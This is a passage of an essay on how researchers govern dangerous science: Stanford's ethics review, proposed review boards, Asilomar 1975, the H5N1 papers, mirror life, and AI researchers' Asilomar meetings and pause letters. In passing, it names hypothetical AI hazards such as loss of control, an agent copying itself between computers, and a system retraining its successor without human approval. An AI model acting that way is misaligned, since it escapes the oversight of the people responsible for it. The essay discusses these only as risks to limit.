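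Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) addresses two weaknesses of conference review by starting before the research begins and controlling its funding. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute attach a statement to their proposal, usually about a page long. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how the project's design will reduce them. The institute first judges scientific merit, then sends the proposals it wants to fund to the ESR.

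At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from another discipline. They give written comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel then clears a project or asks the researchers to respond. The institute releases the money only after the review is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

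| | When review happens | Main concern | What reviewers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Before work with human subjects | Harm to those subjects | Stop the work from starting |
| Conference ethics review | After most of the research | Conduct of the research and effects on society | Recommend changes or rejection |
| ESR | Before the grant is released | Effects on society, groups and the world | Delay the grant or recommend against it |

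In its first year, the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41 projects. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. In a survey of the small projects' lead researchers, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again, though some only if required.

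The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four named a concrete change they had made, and six more were at an early stage and expected the process to affect their work later. One engineer reorganised a project around privacy. Another researcher might have changed how the team gathered data, but the team had already gathered it, which shows why review has to come early.

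Some of the changes were only promises. One team was developing a way to detect stress at work, and both the team and the panel worried that employers or repressive governments would use it for surveillance. The project passed after the researchers agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper they published. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop a government from removing the protections.

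Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns of applicants and panellists into 14 themes, including unrepresentative data, privacy and misuse. Catastrophe was not one of the themes, and the closest was "harms to society", for which their example was job losses. Many of the projects applied AI to subjects such as medicine or education, so these priorities may have been sensible. But we can therefore learn little from the ESR's first year about how such a panel would handle a proposal to build self-improving AI.

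The procedure might also need changing to deal with catastrophic risk. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the ESR began requiring them to say what they would do about it. That requirement works well for biased data, which a team can measure and correct. With catastrophic risk, people mainly dispute the probability, and often nobody knows of a precaution that would work.

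### Proposals aimed at catastrophe

Several authors have proposed reviews that would address catastrophic risk directly. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox similarly proposed, in "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" (2013), that boards modelled on IRBs decide which AI projects might lead to general AI. Those projects would face restrictions ranging from supervision and funding limits to partial or complete bans, while safety research would be encouraged.

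Ethics boards looking for general AI would have had trouble recognising the important projects. Few academic projects that openly pursued general AI led to current systems. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, which a board would probably have classified as narrow and approved.

A board at a single university would also do little about the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes a hazardous result is 88%. If review halves the 10% error rate at ten of the groups, that chance falls only to 79%. If review halves the error rate at all 20, the chance falls to 64%.

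Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a lighter procedure in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022). Researchers would attach a sheet to a paper explaining how the work might reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The sheet would cover the work's direct and indirect effects, whether its benefits depended on fragile assumptions, and whether it could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. For example, a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable and more attractive to build. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to improve safety relative to capability, rather than assume that any improvement would help.

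The sheet prompts authors to reason about the danger, which a general question about negative impacts does not. But Hendrycks and Mazeika designed it mainly for people who already want to reduce existential risk. Authors who consider the subject baseless could fill it in with a few dismissive sentences, as some did with their NeurIPS statements. The sheet would affect those authors only if an independent reader judged their answers.

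### Bureaucracy, expertise and academic freedom

A short ethics statement takes little time to write. At two hours each, the statements in all 1,898 NeurIPS papers of 2020 would have taken about two person-years across the conference. Researchers still often complain that ethics review wastes time. One engineer who went through several rounds with the ESR called part of it "busy work" because the questions were not going to change the design. A more serious worry is that a completed form makes people feel that somebody has dealt with the danger. Reviewers could reduce both problems by clearing harmless projects quickly and spending their time on the few that might be dangerous.

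Finding those few requires expertise that reviewers may not have. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, of which 20 would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe. If reviewers recognise 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will flag 16 dangerous papers and 999 harmless ones. Rejecting all 1,015 would be absurd, but specialists could read them more closely. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers to a paper's field, which would make their criticism more credible to authors. But specialists have an interest in their field's success, so a panel should include some outsiders, as the ESR's does.

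The figures are also optimistic, since nobody knows whether reviewers could recognise close to 80% of dangerous papers. Few people in 2017 foresaw what would be built with the transformer. Review will work better for projects with an obvious hazard, such as an agent that copies itself between computers, than for general methods whose uses appear later.

The hardest objection to answer is that ethics review threatens academic freedom. One researcher who took part in the ESR said that unless a project was clearly hurting people, one must "have faith that the questions we ask will ultimately lead to a positive outcome". Others feared that the panel would stop people from studying important dangers. Bernstein and colleagues reply that academics can still find money elsewhere, but acknowledge that this answer would be weaker if such reviews became widespread. A board that no funder could bypass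 would be more effective against catastrophe but also a greater threat to academic freedom, because researchers could not avoid it.

Academics already accept some limits. Funders reject most proposals on merit, and an IRB can stop a study that endangers its subjects. There seems to be little reason to protect 200 volunteers in a study but no one outside the laboratory. However, harm to volunteers is usually easier to foresee than the long-term effects of an idea, and a board with a vague mandate could suppress work that its members or the government disliked. That danger would be smaller if the board could consider only harm on the scale of civilisation, had to publish its reasons and allowed appeals. It would also help if the board could delay research for a fixed period but not ban it. Such delays would resemble the temporary moratoria that some scientists have adopted voluntarily.

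## Asilomar and other limits that researchers set themselves

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to stop some of the most exciting experiments in their field. Scientists had just learned to cut DNA out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and nobody knew whether the altered microbes could make people ill. Two of the eleven, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had invented much of the technique. Biologists are as curious as computer scientists and compete as hard to publish first. Their actions then and in two later disputes are therefore evidence about whether such a field can accept a hazard norm.

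### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, chaired the group. He had already postponed one of his own experiments in 1971, after colleagues worried about what would happen if the result escaped. The letter named two kinds of experiment that everyone should put off and a third that people should think hard about before doing. Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere had observed the pause.

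Scientists each give up much less when they all pause than when one pauses alone, because nobody loses a discovery to a rival who is also waiting. Connor Leahy's complaint about GPT-2, that careers depend on being first, applied less here. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and that the letter's signers knew most of them.

The pause was meant to last until an international meeting, held at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people came, mostly scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues report in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that participants accepted almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate physical and biological containment. Physical containment meant sealed rooms and filtered air, while biological containment meant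 using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments required more of both, and scientists were to avoid a few entirely.

Most researchers gave up certain experiments for about seven months and then accepted some inconvenience. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into rules (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The rules bound anyone who took NIH money, which included most university biologists, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. The NIH enforced them. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval in 1980, he lost federal grants and stepped down as head of his division. A microbiologist interviewed by Nathan and Hyams had this sort of penalty in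 mind when praising academic incentives.

Researchers followed the limits, and the NIH relaxed them from the late 1970s as no evidence of harm appeared. James Watson publicly regretted signing the 1974 letter. Most biologists now think the original danger was small. Good containment would also explain the absence of accidents, but the precautions placed little burden on research in either case.

### What the meeting left out

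Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that Asilomar, which people often hold up as the model of scientists governing themselves, was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, technical talk crowded out the question of who would be affected, and the participants did not start on guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability. If Campos is right, the participants acted out of fear of being sued as well as conscience.

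The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, since four days was barely enough to agree on laboratory safety. The participants therefore agreed on how to prevent accidents but did not address deliberate misuse. At that time the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

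Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha developed this criticism in "CRISPR Democracy" (2015). They argued that experts at Asilomar took a broad public question, what people should do with the power to redesign life, and narrowed it to how to keep microbes in the laboratory, which experts could answer.

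In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to look into them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, and the city agreed. Scientists' usual worry about admitting outsiders is that frightened people will ban everything. One well-run board doesn't prove much, but it gives some reason to think the public can follow the argument, which is more than the scientists' assumption has behind it.

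### Publishing the H5N1 studies

The biologists at Asilomar discussed experiments that most of them had not yet done, but the experiments disputed in 2011 were already finished. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The NIH had funded both teams, partly to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic.

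In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods. A month later 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would voluntarily pause this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it.

The pause lasted about a year, but the restriction on publishing lasted just over three months. Nobody had found a workable way to send the missing details only to the health officials and researchers who needed them, and participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, mostly influenza specialists, preferred to publish everything. In March 2012 the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export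 licence, which he did under protest. Both papers were out by the end of June.

Scientists who paused their research lost time, as did their competitors, whereas leaving out the methods would have removed the part of the paper that other scientists can check and build on, after all the work had been done. It would also have protected less than it seemed to, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and the controversy had made it widely known what was possible. There was also a sincere argument that publishing would help health officials watch for similar changes in wild viruses, so it would be unfair to attribute the outcome to ambition, even though ambition also favored publication.

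Funders made the decisions after that. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014, resumed in 2017 with case-by-case review, and tightened its policy again in 2025.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life builds its DNA and proteins almost entirely from one form of each molecule. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one.

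In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. Making the bacteria would be extremely difficult, and it might reveal something about how cells work or how life began. It might also have medical uses. The foundation paid for early work, and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

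In 1992, chemists at Purdue University warned in print that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. The warning had little effect because the idea seemed so remote. According to Glass, nobody at the 2019 meeting was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease.

The concern came from outside the project. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried, and in 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope, but found that "something about it was new to every person". A larger group, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the first National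 Science Foundation grant, then spent months trying to prove the fear wrong. Glass said that he started feeling more ill the longer he went through the arguments.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the natural predators of bacteria might not attack them. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of species, including humans. They recommended that nobody make such organisms, or fund attempts to, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be dangerous. Making them had been a long-term goal for some of the scientists, and most of the group had at first been sceptical of the danger.

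The researchers who renounced mirror life gave up less than the headlines implied. They thought it was at least a decade away, so no one was abandoning a result within reach, and they believed scientists could make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror proteins for research or drugs, and they wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue, so Adamala and Glass still had plenty of research open to them.

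Still, this is unusually good evidence about why scientists disengage. They were presumably as curious in 2024 as in 2019, and grants had rewarded them for pursuing the goal, not for doubting it. They disengaged after learning things that immunologists already knew, which suggests that their earlier enthusiasm came largely from not knowing them. The evidence calls for some caution because researchers who were not persuaded did not sign, and because a foundation was by then paying for work on the danger, which gave scientists an incentive to worry about it.

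Enforcement so far rests mainly with funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports similar commitments from several American funders. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly declared that no one should ever create mirror life. These declarations are not binding, but they are more than AI researchers had managed at a comparable stage.

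Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no group still trying to create mirror life, so the limit has held. But it has not really been tested, since experts think the technical obstacles would take another 10 to 30 years to overcome. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, describes a possible way to detect mirror life, which may make violations easier to catch.

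### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone defends making a mirror organism. The scientists who object are mostly defending the research that comes before it.

Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that hard limits on basic research would be premature. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell needs hundreds or thousands of components, many of which nobody has characterised. He wrote that if scientists impose moratoria for dangers this distant, they would have to do the same across chemistry, physics and computer science. Esvelt's answer, which resembles Hans Jonas's rule, is that a small economic benefit can't justify risking the whole future of humanity.

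That answer works better against mirror bacteria than against Zhu's own research, which has considerable benefits. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke milder immune reactions, and dozens of them are already drug candidates. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala thinks that once somebody had one, the remaining steps to mirror bacteria would be fairly straightforward, and she would draw the line there. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified version since 2016 because it could speed up drug discovery, so he would lose more than she would if researchers adopted her limit.

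Others doubt the danger itself. The immunologists' society AAI (2025) reports that Dimitri Perrin thought the warning needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs available. Ratmir Derda of the University of Alberta points out in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that the body already recognises some mirror-image sugars. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to the human race. Yet the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a September 2025 workshop, credits Ellington with suggesting that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

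Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead. Scientists would carry on until somebody builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and governments would then bring in rules, because a mirror cell would still be much harder to build. A visible milestone is a good idea, but this one comes late. Adamala and colleagues expect that a method for building an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts would also work for a mirror one, once the mirror parts existed. If chemists had already made those parts, there might be little time left to legislate.

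Even two signers of the 2024 warning, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, later joined three other scholars in asking for "a clear, practicable line" in *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Both sides say they want research that can reduce some of the uncertainty without crossing any line, such as studies of how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules.

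### AI researchers go to Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, the AI researchers' association, commissioned a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members included Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, and Andrew Ng, who went on to help found Google Brain. AAAI asked the panel, among other things, to reflect on the value of guidelines for research. After months of email and telephone calls, the members met at Asilomar in February 2009.

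Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the panel's results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of three subgroups took up loss of control, including I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion". The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that people could work out how likely one was. The interim report contains no proposal to limit any research.

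The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. This is hard to reconcile with the request for research on how likely those outcomes were, and it might have been wiser to do that research before reassuring the public. The panel did better on misuse, where it urged work on defences against malicious software that learns, even though no one yet had evidence of such attacks.

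Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, and partly for the symbolism. They acknowledged that their situation was otherwise unlike that of 1975, when molecular biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough and a moratorium. AI researchers said they found their own field's progress a little disappointing.

So the panel had considered the arguments and disagreed with them, for reasons that were sensible in 2009. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell who chaired it with Horvitz, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that members saw no high urgency and found the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Researchers should reconsider their views in this way when the evidence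 changes. But in 2009 the panel had not named any result that should prompt the field to meet again. Horvitz's eventual follow-up was the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a standing programme of reports on AI and its effects.

The criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference applies more strongly to this panel, which consisted almost entirely of AI researchers and treated outsiders' fear mainly as something to correct.

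### "Beneficial" and not "undirected"

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers, executives and scholars from other fields to Asilomar. They produced a list of 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The first is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence".

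This principle directly challenges research for its own sake. It implies that anyone who wants to build a general intelligence just to see how one arises has the wrong goal. Vannevar Bush would have objected that useful knowledge comes from people who aren't looking for a use. Yet 5,720 people signed the Asilomar principles, about 1,800 of them researchers in AI or robotics. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

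They could sign easily because the principle forbids nothing in particular. Jeff Clune's 2019 programme would violate it if curiosity were his only reason, but he also expected general AI to do more good than harm, which is enough to comply. Another principle calls for strict safety and control measures on AI that recursively improves itself, but doesn't specify the measures or who would check them. By contrast, Berg's 1974 letter listed specific kinds of experiment, so biologists could tell whether one they planned was covered.

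California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 but did not make them enforceable. In March 2023 the institute made a more specific request in an open letter, asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading company stopped in response. LeCun, who had signed the principles, rejected the letter. Musk, who signed both, announced a new AI company that July.

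By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The institute lists 134,015 signatories to the call. Only governments could enforce such a prohibition, so researchers were no longer setting the limit themselves.

### Why biology was easier

The 1974 pause and the one requested in 2023 were about the same length, so the time lost can't explain why scientists accepted the first and companies ignored the second. The difference in what each group stood to lose matters more. In 1974 the biotechnology industry barely existed, and the scientists who paused were salaried academics. AI companies in 2023 had investors, products and competitors they did not trust to stop. Public funders such as the NIH could also make a biologist's career very difficult, but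 no agency had that kind of power over a company spending its own money.

Biologists could also specify what they wanted to prevent, by listing kinds of experiment or, with mirror life, naming an organism. The nearest equivalent in AI was "more powerful than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so an outsider could not have said who had exceeded that limit.

Containment made agreement possible in 1975 because it let nearly everyone carry on working. A laboratory can destroy a culture of bacteria that need special conditions to survive, but a trained model is a file that anyone can easily copy once somebody has posted it online, as happened with LLaMA. Mirror life is closer to AI in this respect. Adamala and colleagues reject containment as a solution because laboratories have accidents and because, once a mirror bacterium weakened for safety existed, removing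 its safeguards would be comparatively easy. The same is true of open-weight models. If researchers can't rely on containment, the remaining option is not to build the organism or model, which is a much harder limit to accept when it would be valuable.

Biologists disagreed loudly about the hazard in 1975 and still disagree about mirror life, but they agreed on what to do because the precaution required giving up little compared with the harm it might prevent. In AI, the capability researchers want is largely the same one that creates the hazard. Chemists can make a mirror drug without making a mirror bacterium, but nobody can build a machine that does all of a scientist's work without taking on the risks of a machine that capable.

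Researchers could still agree to narrower limits, such as stopping before they let a system retrain its own successor without human approval, as Adamala would stop before the mirror ribosome. They would have to choose the step before anybody was close to taking it, and include people with nothing to gain from taking it. The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025 tried one way of hearing more of those people. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes 27 statements on biotechnology, each of which needed support from only 10% of attendees. A threshold that low won't produce a rule, but it allows issues to be recorded even if the majority would have preferred not to discuss them.
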